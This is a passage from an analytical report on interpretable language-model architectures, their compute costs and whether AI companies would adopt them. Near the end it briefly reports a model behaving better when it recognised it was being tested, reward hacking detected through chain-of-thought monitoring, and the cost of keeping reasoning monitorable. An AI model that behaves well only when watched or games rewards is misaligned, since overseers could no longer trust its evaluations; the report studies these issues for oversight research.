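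Performance also fell considerably on ordinary text. Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to the attention heads of a model with 410 million parameters and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia. With eight codes active per head, its loss was 2.74, compared with 2.41 without codebooks. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters reached 2.72, so the codebooks cancelled out the benefit of the larger model's extra parameters. With 64 active codes per head, the loss was 2.55, but an analyst then has eight times as many active codes to explain.

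### Wide layers with few active neurons

Making a layer wider can compensate for having few active neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small models on children's stories with MLPs of different widths. Each model kept only its $K$ most active neurons per layer, or all of them in the models used for comparison. If $M$ is the number of neurons divided by the width of the residual stream, the final loss was roughly

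$$L=1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

According to this formula, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide brings it back down.

The main model kept 8 of 8,192 neurons active. It scored 87 percent on automated labelling, where guessing would give 50 percent. A dense model with the same loss scored 60.5 percent, and a dense model with equally wide layers scored 67 percent, so most of the gain came from limiting how many neurons were active.

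The sparse model had eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss, and it has to compute the input to every neuron before it can choose eight. These results come from five-layer models trained on very simple text, so nobody knows whether the formula holds for larger models.

### Computing features instead of storing them

Mack and colleagues' ParityTransformer (July 2026) makes very wide sparse layers more practical by computing its feature directions instead of storing them. A bottleneck before each MLP lets through only 48 active features. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version, those 48 are selected from nearly 35,000 per layer.

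The model gets a direction from the feature's number, written in binary. Each coordinate checks certain digits of that number and counts the ones among them. If the count is even, the coordinate is positive, and if it's odd, the coordinate is negative. This even-or-odd property is called parity. With four coordinates and three binary digits, features 5 and 4 could have these directions:

| Coordinate | Digits it checks | Feature 5 (101) | Feature 4 (100) |
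|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first and third | +½ | −½ |
| 2 | first and second | −½ | −½ |
| 3 | second and third | −½ | +½ |
| 4 | first | −½ | −½ |

The dot product of the two directions is zero, so they're at right angles. There are far more features than coordinates, so some directions must overlap. Mack and colleagues chose which digits each coordinate checks using a method from error-correcting codes. This method guarantees that no two directions in the 1.3-billion-parameter model have a cosine similarity above about 0.04.

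The model also avoids scoring every feature. It first picks the 16 largest coordinates of the residual stream, which are themselves features. Each is linked to a fixed set of further features, and the model scores only those and keeps the best 32. The feature directions never change during training. Mack and colleagues expect any set of nearly perpendicular directions to work, because the rest of the model can learn what to use each one for.

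### Are built-in features better than sparse autoencoders?

An MLP in a ParityTransformer can use only its 48 features, so an analyst knows that those features are the MLP's real inputs. A sparse autoencoder can't guarantee this. The guarantee doesn't extend to attention, which still reads the ordinary residual stream. Putting bottlenecks before attention as well made the features harder to interpret.

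The built-in features did slightly better than sparse autoencoders on sparse probing but worse on automated labelling. Among them, a specific feature almost never took the place of a more general one, a problem described earlier.

Mack and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward 100 topics, such as religion or space, by strengthening the relevant features. A language model rated how strongly each topic came through on a scale from 0 to 2. The ParityTransformer's best average was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for a sparse autoencoder on a dense model, and both scores are low. The ParityTransformer's text also stayed more fluent as the steering became stronger. The researchers steered the ParityTransformer at many layers and the dense model at only one, because they found that each worked better that way.

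The largest differences came from a test that involved editing a few features to change the model's answer. In one task, the goal was to make a sentence about a nurse continue as if it were about a doctor, with "he" instead of "she". The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits on all three tasks.

This comparison may have been unfair to the autoencoders. On two of the tasks, the researchers edited the dense model at layer 1 but the ParityTransformer at layer 6 or 10, and they edited only at the last token of the prompt. After an edit at layer 1, later attention layers can still get information from "nurse" at its own position, so even a perfect edit at the last token might not change the answer. Editing both models at similar depths, or at every token, would be a better test.

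### The cost of the ParityTransformer

Mack and colleagues report that, at 1.3 billion parameters, the cost is 8 to 14 times that of a dense model. But their measurements give about 8 at that size, as calculated earlier, and the figure of 14 seems to come from the model with 205 million parameters.

The true figure for the smaller model is probably higher, because its dense counterpart stopped partway through a longer training schedule, before the learning rate had fallen as planned. At 1.3 billion parameters, a dense model stopped early in this way needed 6.8 billion tokens, instead of 3 billion, to reach about the same loss.

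The researchers also used one version for the main cost figure and another for the comparison with sparse autoencoders. They trained the second with two extra penalties meant to make its features clearer, and its loss was 2.842, compared with 2.808 for the first. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, closing that gap would take about 20 percent more compute.

Even so, the ParityTransformer is far cheaper to train than a model with sparse weights. Mack and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version for about $640. Faster code can't reduce the cost much further. Even if the model processed each token as quickly as a dense one, the multiplier would only fall from 8 to 6.7. To save more, the model would have to learn more from each token.

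## Concept layers and separated information streams

The ParityTransformer limits each MLP to a few active features, but nobody chooses in advance what those features represent. A concept layer sends the model's final hidden state through a list of concepts people have already named. Other designs change how information moves between layers, for example by keeping attention outputs separate from MLP outputs.

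### Backpacks

The idea of building the output from readable parts is older than concept layers for language models of this size. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every word 16 learned "sense vectors" that stay the same in every context. The vector that determines the next word is a weighted sum of the senses of all the words so far:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{16}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell$$

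Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the word at position $j$, and $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is its weight. The output scores are a linear function of $o_i$, so a sense vector always raises the scores of the same words, and its weight changes only the size of the effect. For example, one sense of "science" raises the scores of "fiction" and "denial", and another raises those of "replication" and "citation".

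An analyst can see what each word contributed to a prediction, but not why it got that much weight, because an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters computes the weights.

The whole Backpack has 170 million parameters, 37 percent more than a 124-million-parameter transformer, and reached nearly the same perplexity (20.1, compared with 20.2). It scored lower on a grammar test, at 76.3 percent compared with 81.9. The smallest Backpack had a similar share of extra parameters but reached a perplexity of 31.5, compared with 34.4 for its transformer counterpart. The benefit of the extra parameters shrank from 0.09 nats to almost nothing as the models grew, which hints that larger Backpacks might do worse than transformers.

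### How Steerling-8B adds up a score

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, uses named concepts. To get the names, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag millions of documents, grouped the tags into about 33,000 concepts, and labelled the training text passage by passage. They then showed people the words typical of a concept and asked how well various names fitted. The machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people scored 3.50. These ratings are good evidence that the names make sense, but they don't show whether the model's activations match them.

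The concept layer splits the final hidden state $h$ into three parts. The score of token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon,\qquad \ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

$K_i$ is the learned vector of named concept $i$, and $k_i$ is its activation, between 0 and 1. $U_j$ and $u_j$ are the same quantities for unnamed concept $j$. The model learns the unnamed concepts without labels, and there are three times as many of them as named ones. $W_y$ holds the output weights for token $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder that the concepts don't account for. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position.

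Suppose the text is "The striker scored a late" and the token is "goal":

| Part | Activation | Effect per unit of activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept: football | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Named concept: business targets | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Remainder | | | 0.4 |
| Total score | | | 2.0 |

If an analyst sets the football activation to zero and holds everything else fixed, the score falls by exactly 1.8.

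The parts always add up exactly to $h$ because the remainder is defined as $h$ minus the concepts. The same would be true of any vectors subtracted from the final hidden state of any transformer. The decomposition is informative only if training makes the concepts meaningful and the remainder small. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained the activations to match the passage labels, trained the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones miss, and randomly dropped the remainder during training so that the model would rely on it less.

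### How much goes through the named concepts

After the main training run and a shorter second one, the concepts accounted for 87.6 percent of the scores in Steerling-8B and the remainder for 12.4 percent. Madsen and colleagues calculated these shares by adding the sizes of the three parts, ignoring their signs. In the example, the named concepts contribute 2.1, the unnamed ones −0.5 and the remainder 0.4, so the concepts' share is 2.6/3.0, or 87 percent.

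That share includes the unnamed concepts. If the named concepts had contributed 0.5 and the unnamed ones 2.1, the share would still be 87 percent, but an analyst would understand much less of the prediction. Contributions that cancel each other also inflate the share. If named concepts contribute 50, unnamed ones −49 and the remainder 1, the concepts' share is 99 percent, but the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2.

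Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the remainder in a smaller model. This forced everything through the concepts, but it reduced capability so much that they put the remainder back.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, set a stricter standard, under which only concepts the user understands may change the prediction. Steerling-8B doesn't meet it, because the unnamed concepts and the remainder can also change the output. Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built to their standard match opaque ones, and they conclude that the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. Their requirements cover what the concepts mean and how the model combines them, but the network that computes the concepts can still be opaque.

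### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs offers Steerling-8B through its product Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that concept layers do little harm to performance. Its best evidence is a set of compute-matched comparisons. Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without a concept layer. Their diffusion models, including Steerling-8B, fill in hidden tokens one block at a time. They trained each of the four types at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget. The budgets span three orders of magnitude and include the concept layer's operations.

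They conclude that the concept layer causes a "small, fixed" offset. This offset is a change in the exponent that describes how quickly the best loss falls with compute:

| Model type | Exponent without concepts | Exponent with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

The exponent is more negative by about a sixth for the next-token models and by more than a third for the diffusion models. The models with concepts therefore improve faster as compute grows, so the gap in loss isn't fixed. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, their loss would fall by about 7 percent relative to the plain next-token models and 12 percent relative to the plain diffusion models.

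Taken literally, these curves mean that models with concepts would eventually overtake the others, but this is unlikely to be a real benefit of the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues point out that the list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the layer takes up about 89 percent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model. This puts the smallest models at a large disadvantage, which shrinks as models grow. The fitted curves also predict that, with unlimited resources, next-token models would still have a loss of 1.19 with concepts and 1.86 without. Since the concept layer passes on the same $h$, it can't let a model represent anything that a plain transformer couldn't, so the lower figure must come from the fit.

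The comparisons are therefore good evidence that the cost doesn't grow over this range, but they don't show how much of it would remain in a large model. Steerling-8B's loss doesn't show this either. The fit to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a next-token model would need about twice the compute to close a gap of that size, so the prediction is too rough to rule out a considerable cost.

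The extra parameters are easier to count. The layer needs one table to detect the named concepts and another to hold their vectors. With 33,000 concepts and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the two tables have about 270 million parameters, which is most of the layer's 4 percent share of an 8-billion-parameter model. With the same number of concepts, that share would fall below 1 percent in the largest models. But Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts, and a million named ones would need 8.2 billion parameters in the current design, about as many as the whole 8-billion model. They would probably have to compress these tables, as they already do for the unnamed concepts.

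In the same runs, all four measures of interpretability improved with compute. Training directly encourages three of them, such as the concepts' share of the score. The fourth is more independent of training. A language model rates how well each concept's name fits the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most, and Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5. None of the four measures compares the concepts with the features that a sparse autoencoder would find in a plain model.

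### Is it competitive?

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. They found its average score to be within about 10 percent of the others' and call it competitive. Splitting the seven tests into mathematics and everything else makes the result look less favourable:

| Model | All seven tests | Two mathematics tests | Other five tests |
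|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 26.2 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 8.7 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 11.7 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 32.4 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 35.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 50.9 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 43.3 | 76.9 |

Steerling-8B beats the two weakest models only because of its mathematics scores, and it has the lowest average on the other five tests. Its mathematics scores depend heavily on the choice of training text. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 14.0 percent to 44.4 percent after the second training run, which included much more mathematics.

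The low scores don't show that concepts hurt performance, either. Steerling-8B had less compute, and its training schedule hid too many tokens, which Madsen and colleagues blame for a decline in its general knowledge. A plain diffusion model with the same data, schedule and compute would be a much better comparison than any of these six. The small-scale sweeps come closer to that, so they deserve more weight.

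### What happens below the concept layer

A concept layer can show that "football" raised the score of "goal", but not how the model identified football as the topic of the text. That computation happens in ordinary attention and MLP layers with billions of parameters, which are as hard to analyze as before. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

The activation of a named concept can also carry information beyond what the name describes. For example, an activation of 0.91 could mean "football, written by a fan" and one of 0.93 "football, written by a journalist". Researchers call this concept leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concept labels alone. If the best possible accuracy is 80 percent and the model reaches 86 percent, the leakage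 is 6 percentage points. Correcting a concept by hand can then make the model's predictions worse, because it erases the extra information.

To prevent leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's own activations with the correct labels at least half the time during the main run. They phased this out in the second run, because no labels are available when people use the model. Training could then push extra information into the activations again. Their rating of concept names wouldn't detect this, since it is based only on the tokens each concept favours.

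Attempts to control the model also suggest that the lower layers don't automatically use the concepts. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the hidden state in earlier layers to make the model write about that concept. After the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly they added the vector. They then trained the model to respond to such changes, which helped raise the score from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines relevance and fluency. Before this extra training, naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16.

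### Keeping attention and MLP outputs apart

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, change every layer instead of only the last. They split the residual stream into two vectors of the same width, $x=x_t+x_e$. The token stream $x_t$ starts as the token's embedding, and only attention adds to it. The context stream $x_e$ starts at zero, and only the MLPs add to it. Attention and the MLPs can both read the sum $x$, but attention takes the values it moves between positions from $x_t$ alone.

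Kerce and Fox also limit how attention heads exchange information. In a model with six heads and a width of 516, an ordinary output matrix has 266,256 weights, which can mix any of the 516 numbers with any other. Their preferred alternative has only 36 weights, one for each pair of heads, so an analyst can read the exchange from a 6-by-6 table. In the strictest version, each head works only on its own 86 numbers. The same split can apply to the MLP.

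They trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters on school texts:

| Mixing between heads in attention | Mixing in the MLP | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 2.42 |
| One number per pair of heads | Unrestricted | 2.48 |
| None | Unrestricted | 2.50 |
| None | None | 2.62 |

Restricting attention alone raises the loss much less than restricting both attention and the MLP. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, the second model would need about 1.7 times the compute to match the first, and the last would need about 5 times. School texts are probably more predictable than the text used to fit that curve, which would make the true multipliers smaller. The restricted models also have fewer parameters, so their smaller size may explain part of the gap.

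However, the first model in the table already keeps the two streams separate, so it isn't a standard transformer. In another series of runs, with a larger vocabulary and less training, separating the streams raised the loss by 0.09, from 2.58 to 2.67, which is more than the 0.06 increase that Kerce and Fox give for their recommended design. They also report a loss of 2.84 for a six-head model that has nearly the same width as the one that reached 2.48, and the same kind of mixing, vocabulary size and number of passes through the data. Such a large difference makes it hard to trust small gaps between single runs.

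The version most useful to an analyst may be the one whose token stream never changes, so that attention always fetches values from the original embeddings. This partly answers Meister and colleagues' objection that attention weights point to vectors in which earlier layers have already mixed many words. A head that attends to the fifth token retrieves information about that token only, though earlier layers still influence which token the head attends to. This version's loss was 2.66, about the same as with a changing token stream.

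Kerce and Fox offer less convincing evidence that the two streams do different jobs. Removing the token stream from a trained model raised the loss by 36 percent, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5 percent. But the token stream contains the embeddings, so removing it would be harmful regardless of what attention had added to it. A test of head specialization is more encouraging. In the model without mixing between attention heads, one head attended most strongly to the noun that a pronoun or description referred to in 48 percent of cases, compared with 25 to 30 percent for heads in the unrestricted model.

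### Replacing attention with prototypes

The Prototype Transformer removes direct connections between tokens altogether. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, replace each attention layer with 32 channels, each of which has a learned vector called a prototype. A token writes to the channels whose prototypes it resembles. Later tokens read the average of what earlier tokens wrote:

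$$m_{ik}=\frac{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{jk}\,v_j}{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{jk}},\qquad \mathrm{out}_i=U\sum_{k=1}^{32}r_{ik}\,m_{ik}$$

Here $v_j$ is the information from token $j$, $w_{jk}$ is how strongly that token writes to channel $k$, and $r_{ik}$ is how strongly token $i$ reads from it. The learned number $\beta_k$ sets how quickly information in the channel decays. At $\beta_k = 0.9$, a token's influence halves every 6.6 tokens, and at 0.99 it halves every 69. If two unrelated subjects share a channel, their information mixes, which creates training pressure toward one subject per channel.

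The averaging also prevents a later token from retrieving one earlier token exactly, which is the main weakness of this design. When Yordanov and colleagues doubled the text length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens in a small model, perplexity rose from 80.7 to 83.0, while a standard LLaMA-style model's perplexity fell from 62.7 to 61.9.

In the largest test, with 12 layers, the Prototype Transformer had a perplexity of 29.5 and the standard model 25.8. The gap is 0.13 nats, which corresponds to about 1.7 times the compute on the refitted Chinchilla curve. On a set of language-understanding tasks, the Prototype Transformer averaged 67.6 and the standard model 71.6. In separate speed tests, it trained at a third to half the standard model's speed, though better code could help. However, the Prototype Transformer generated text faster than the standard model from 32,000 tokens on, and a language model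 that judged samples of generated text preferred its writing.

Yordanov and colleagues think it fairer to compare their model with others whose computation grows linearly with text length. That makes sense for someone choosing among such models, but anyone who wants to replace softmax attention needs to know how the model compares with it.

A language model rated how clearly each prototype represented one theme, on a scale from 1 to 10. Prototypes averaged 6.5, features from a sparse autoencoder on the standard model 5.9 or less, and the standard model's attention heads 5.0. Like other ratings of top examples, these don't cover weaker activations, because they used only the ten text sequences that activated each unit most strongly. Even in those ten sequences, the rater found an average of 3.9 unrelated themes per prototype.

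Switching prototypes off gives better evidence because it tests what they do. Disabling one that seemed to represent women lowered the probability of the word "women" by 16.6 percent in the most affected sentence and barely changed perplexity. The average reduction was only 3.1 percent, so most of the information the model uses to predict "women" must be elsewhere, possibly in its MLPs, which are the same SwiGLU layers as in the standard model.

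## Whether AI companies would adopt these changes

Researchers built nearly all of the models described so far to learn from them. A company that sells access to its models also has to weigh the benefits of a more analyzable component against the added expense and any loss of performance. Elhage and colleagues wrote that persuading a company to spend millions of dollars more on an equally capable model "seems like a tough sell", even if the model became dramatically easier to interpret. They still thought a large gain in interpretability might justify a minor loss of performance.

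### What a compute multiplier costs

When Elhage and colleagues wrote this in 2022, they put the cost of training the largest language models in the millions of dollars. It is now much higher. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI spending, estimates that xAI spent $490 million on training Grok 4, which it released in 2025. The run took about 246 million hours of computing on NVIDIA's H100 chips, at about $2 per hour. These figures are uncertain because they rest on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up its training after Grok 3. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though there may be larger undisclosed ones.

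Suppose xAI had wanted to reach the same loss with a component that needs more compute. On 100,000 H100s, the original run would take about 102 days. The extra costs would be:

| Compute multiplier | Extra cost | Extra training time | Lag without extra spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | $4.9 million | 1 day | 2 days |
| 1.15 | $74 million | 15 days | 1 month |
| 10 | $4.4 billion | 2.5 years | 17 months |

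The last column applies to a company that keeps its budget the same and accepts a weaker model. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A multiplier of $m$ therefore puts a company about $\ln m/\ln 5$ years behind its rivals.

Actual replacements have had very different costs. SoLU slowed training by less than 1 percent, while the ParityTransformer took about 8 times as long to train as a dense model. Loshchilov and Ginsburg put SwiGLU's advantage over squared ReLU at 15 to 20 percent.

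A multiplier of 1.01 would raise Grok 4's cost by 1%, which is less than the uncertainty in the estimate of that cost. A large company could afford $74 million, but it might not want to fall a month behind its competitors. With a multiplier of 10, the company would need far more chips to avoid waiting 2.5 years. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources, since a company that starts later can use better chips and training methods.

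The final training run is also only a small part of what companies spend to develop a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate its share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never release.

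OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this research and development compute. A component that made only the final runs 15 percent more expensive would have cost it about $75 million, but one that slowed all of this work by 15 percent would have cost $750 million. The actual cost would probably be in between, because some of the work, such as generating synthetic data, could use existing models.

### Running costs, GPU code and risk

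The cost of running a trained model (inference) may matter more than the cost of training it. The most compute-efficient way to make up for a worse component is to train a larger model on more text. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the best model size grows as training compute to the power 0.51. A component that requires 1.15 times the training compute calls for a model about 7 percent larger, and one that requires 10 times the compute calls for a model about 3.3 times as large. The cost of processing each token rises by roughly the same proportion.

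Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to inference, which is only an illustrative guess, a 7 percent increase in inference spending would add about $350 million per quarter. That is nearly five times the one-off training cost of $74 million in the Grok 4 example. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), gives Anthropic's revenue for the quarter as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11 percent. The extra $350 million would be about a fifth of the adjusted operating profit implied by those figures.

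A company could avoid the higher inference cost by keeping the model the same size and training it on even more text. A replacement can also make inference cheaper, as entmax attention did on very long texts, and those savings could outweigh a higher training cost.

New components also need new GPU code, and small experiments don't reveal all the work involved. For example, each SoLU neuron's output depends on every other neuron in its layer. In large models, companies split a layer across several chips, which would have to exchange information to compute SoLU exactly. Elhage and colleagues avoided this by applying the softmax and the extra LayerNorm separately to each chip's share of the neurons. Informal tests suggested that this did little harm, but their largest models therefore used a slightly different component from their small ones.

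An untested component might also fail partway through an expensive run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the news publication Transformer, quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on the need for experiments before a long pretraining run: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing".

If a new component had a 5 percent chance of ruining a run like Grok 4's, the expected loss would be about $25 million, or five times the cost of a 1.01 multiplier. A company would probably notice the problem early and restart from a saved copy, so the real loss should be smaller. But the risk is real, since one of the best modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested at 1.2 billion parameters broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion.

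### What companies have changed so far

Companies do change the transformer when they expect a better or cheaper model. Four changes have become common in recent models:

| Change | Benefit to the company | Effect on analysis |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | Simpler computation and slightly lower loss | Little, because it still divides by a number that depends on the whole vector |
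| SwiGLU instead of GELU | Lower loss for the same compute | Harder, because each neuron reads its input twice |
| Expert layers | Lower loss for the same number of operations | Possibly easier, because unused experts contribute exactly zero |
| Top-k sparse attention | Cheaper processing of long texts | Possibly easier, because most tokens get a weight of zero |

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a form of top-k attention in its V3.2 models in 2025. A small extra network scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention layer uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. An analyst can ignore the other tokens when studying that layer's output, but has to study the extra network to learn why they scored lower.

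Efficiency and quality are enough to explain all four changes, and any benefit to analysts was a side effect. This fits the idea that an analyzable component spreads only if it also improves efficiency or quality. The evidence is limited, though, because companies have rarely been able to choose a component that was clearly easier to analyze and had only a small, well-measured loss of efficiency or quality at large scale.

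Steerling-8B is a partial counterexample. Guide Labs gave it a concept layer that adds parameters and may reduce performance. But Guide Labs sells interpretability, so the layer is part of the product and can bring in revenue to offset its cost.

NVIDIA's use of squared ReLU shows that a company may release a large model with a component that isn't the best available by loss alone. So a penalty of 10 or 20 percent may not rule out a component that has other advantages. But there is no sign that NVIDIA chose squared ReLU to make its models easier to analyze, and there is no clear public example of a leading company knowingly accepting worse performance in its main model for that reason.

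### Better tools for unmodified models

Companies have less reason to adopt more analyzable components if researchers can analyze ordinary models well enough. Arora and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that researchers can. They looked for circuits in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has softmax attention, RMSNorm, SwiGLU and dense weights, so it has nearly all of the obstacles to analysis that replacement components are meant to remove.

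The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The sentences in a pair differed only in whether the relevant noun was singular or plural.

To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measured the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. Let $m$ be this difference in the intact model, $m_0$ the difference when every neuron is at its average, and $m_C$ the difference when only the circuit works normally. Then

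$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m_C-m_0}{m-m_0}$$

where each difference is an average over the test sentences. A value of 1 means that the circuit accounts for the whole preference. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. The same formula then gives a measure they call completeness, which should be close to 0 if the circuit includes everything that matters. For example, if the intact model's score is 4, the baseline is 0, the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the model without the circuit gives 0.2, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

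Many researchers had assumed that neurons were poor units for finding circuits. Arora and colleagues found that neurons had looked poor partly because earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after the output weights have mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

They also ranked neurons with a better method, RelP. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two sentences in a pair, and they ran it with ten backward passes through the model. RelP uses only one backward pass and treats the model as linear around a particular input by freezing the division in RMSNorm, the sigmoid in SiLU and the attention weights.

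With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and the researchers counted a neuron separately at each position in the text. Sparse autoencoder features did no better in circuits of the same size. Tests on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, supported this conclusion.

RelP freezes the same parts of the transformer that other researchers have tried to replace. Freezing normalization caused large errors in GPT-2 Small, but Arora and colleagues tested their circuits in the original model, so such errors affect only which neurons they chose. A rough approximation can therefore be good enough for finding a circuit if researchers then test the circuit in the original model.

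The method also worked on a question that takes two steps, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changing their activity changed the answer. This result is more impressive than the one on the grammar task because it shows something about how the model reasons. But after finding the neurons that matter, someone still has to work out what they represent. Both tasks are also much simpler than most of what people use language models for.

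Companies already use interpretability tools that don't require a new architecture. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes using sparse autoencoders and related methods to study whether the model recognized that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed some of the internal representations involved, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that its good behaviour in those tests depended partly on recognizing that they were tests.

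OpenAI relies more on monitoring the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. According to Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), this monitoring is an important part of the company's safety strategy, and OpenAI already uses it to detect reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

### What these tools can't guarantee

Sparse autoencoders only approximate a model's activations, so they may leave out or distort something the model uses. Their features can also change from one training run to another, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists among their known failures. If two autoencoders give different features for the same model, an analyst can't assume that either set is complete.

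Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model, but a neuron circuit can still be misleading. Faithfulness is a ratio of averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the intact model scores 4 on each of two sentences, the circuit scores 6 and 2, and the baseline is zero. Faithfulness would be 1, even though the circuit is off by half on both sentences.

Circuit searches also start from a known behaviour. A company doing a safety assessment also wants to find harmful behaviour that nobody has thought to test for, and a circuit for verb agreement doesn't help with that.

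A replacement can sometimes give a guarantee, as the ParityTransformer does by limiting what its MLPs can read. But no replacement so far guarantees a faithful account of a whole capable model, so a company that adopted one would still need post-hoc tools.

### Using analyzable models without selling them

A company could keep its ordinary model in production and train an analyzable copy, perhaps smaller or limited to one kind of text, to explain it. This wouldn't slow down the product or make it less capable. Gao and colleagues tried this approach using bridges between a weight-sparse model and a dense one. But a copy that gives the same answers may compute them differently, so researchers would have to check every important finding in the production model.

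Conversion after training ties the explanation more closely to the product if the company sells the converted model. In the experiments described earlier, converting a model to entmax or ReLU took another 3 to 4 percent of the original training tokens. For a model like Grok 4, the same share of the training cost would be $15 million to $20 million. But the ReLU models didn't fully recover their performance, and the largest models tested had 7 billion parameters. A company would also have to repeat its safety tests, because conversion can change how a model works.

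Conversion also lets a company postpone the decision. It can train its model as usual, try the replacement on a copy, and abandon the replacement if the results are poor. If it instead trains with the new component from the start and the component fails, it may lose the whole training run.

The cheapest option is to use analyzable components only in research models. Gao and colleagues hope that fully explaining a model as capable as GPT-3 would help researchers develop a general theory of how such models work. GPT-3 took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations to train, which would cost roughly $300,000 at Grok 4's price per operation. If weight sparsity makes training 100 to 1,000 times as expensive, the total would be about $30 million to $300 million, which a large company could afford. There is also a technical obstacle, because Gao and colleagues haven't yet managed to keep much smaller models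 easy to interpret.

Lessons from a research model may also not apply to larger ones. Elhage and colleagues concluded this from SoLU, whose benefit shrank sharply in their 64-layer model. They argued that researchers should test interpretability ideas on the largest models, but companies have the most reason to protect those models from experiments.

### What companies say about paying for oversight

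The clearest public statement about accepting tradeoffs for easier oversight concerns chains of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces the term "monitorability tax" for what a company gives up to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor.

OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, then trained them all further on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model with different amounts of reasoning. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor, but it used more compute for each answer. When the larger model reasoned long enough to use the same amount of compute, it was slightly more capable than the smaller one but harder to monitor.

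OpenAI writes that "it may become necessary to pay such a tax" to deploy models safely as they improve and companies use them in higher-stakes settings. The company acknowledges that oversight can be worth a loss of capability, but it doesn't promise to accept one. The experiment included only one training run per model size and didn't account for how much longer users would have to wait.

A company could limit this tax by using the smaller model only for risky tasks, and it could switch back whenever it liked. A replacement component would affect every user for as long as the model was in service, so OpenAI's openness to the tax is only weak evidence that it would accept a less efficient architecture. OpenAI also describes chain-of-thought monitoring as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, so it doesn't treat monitoring as a reason to stop studying models' internals.

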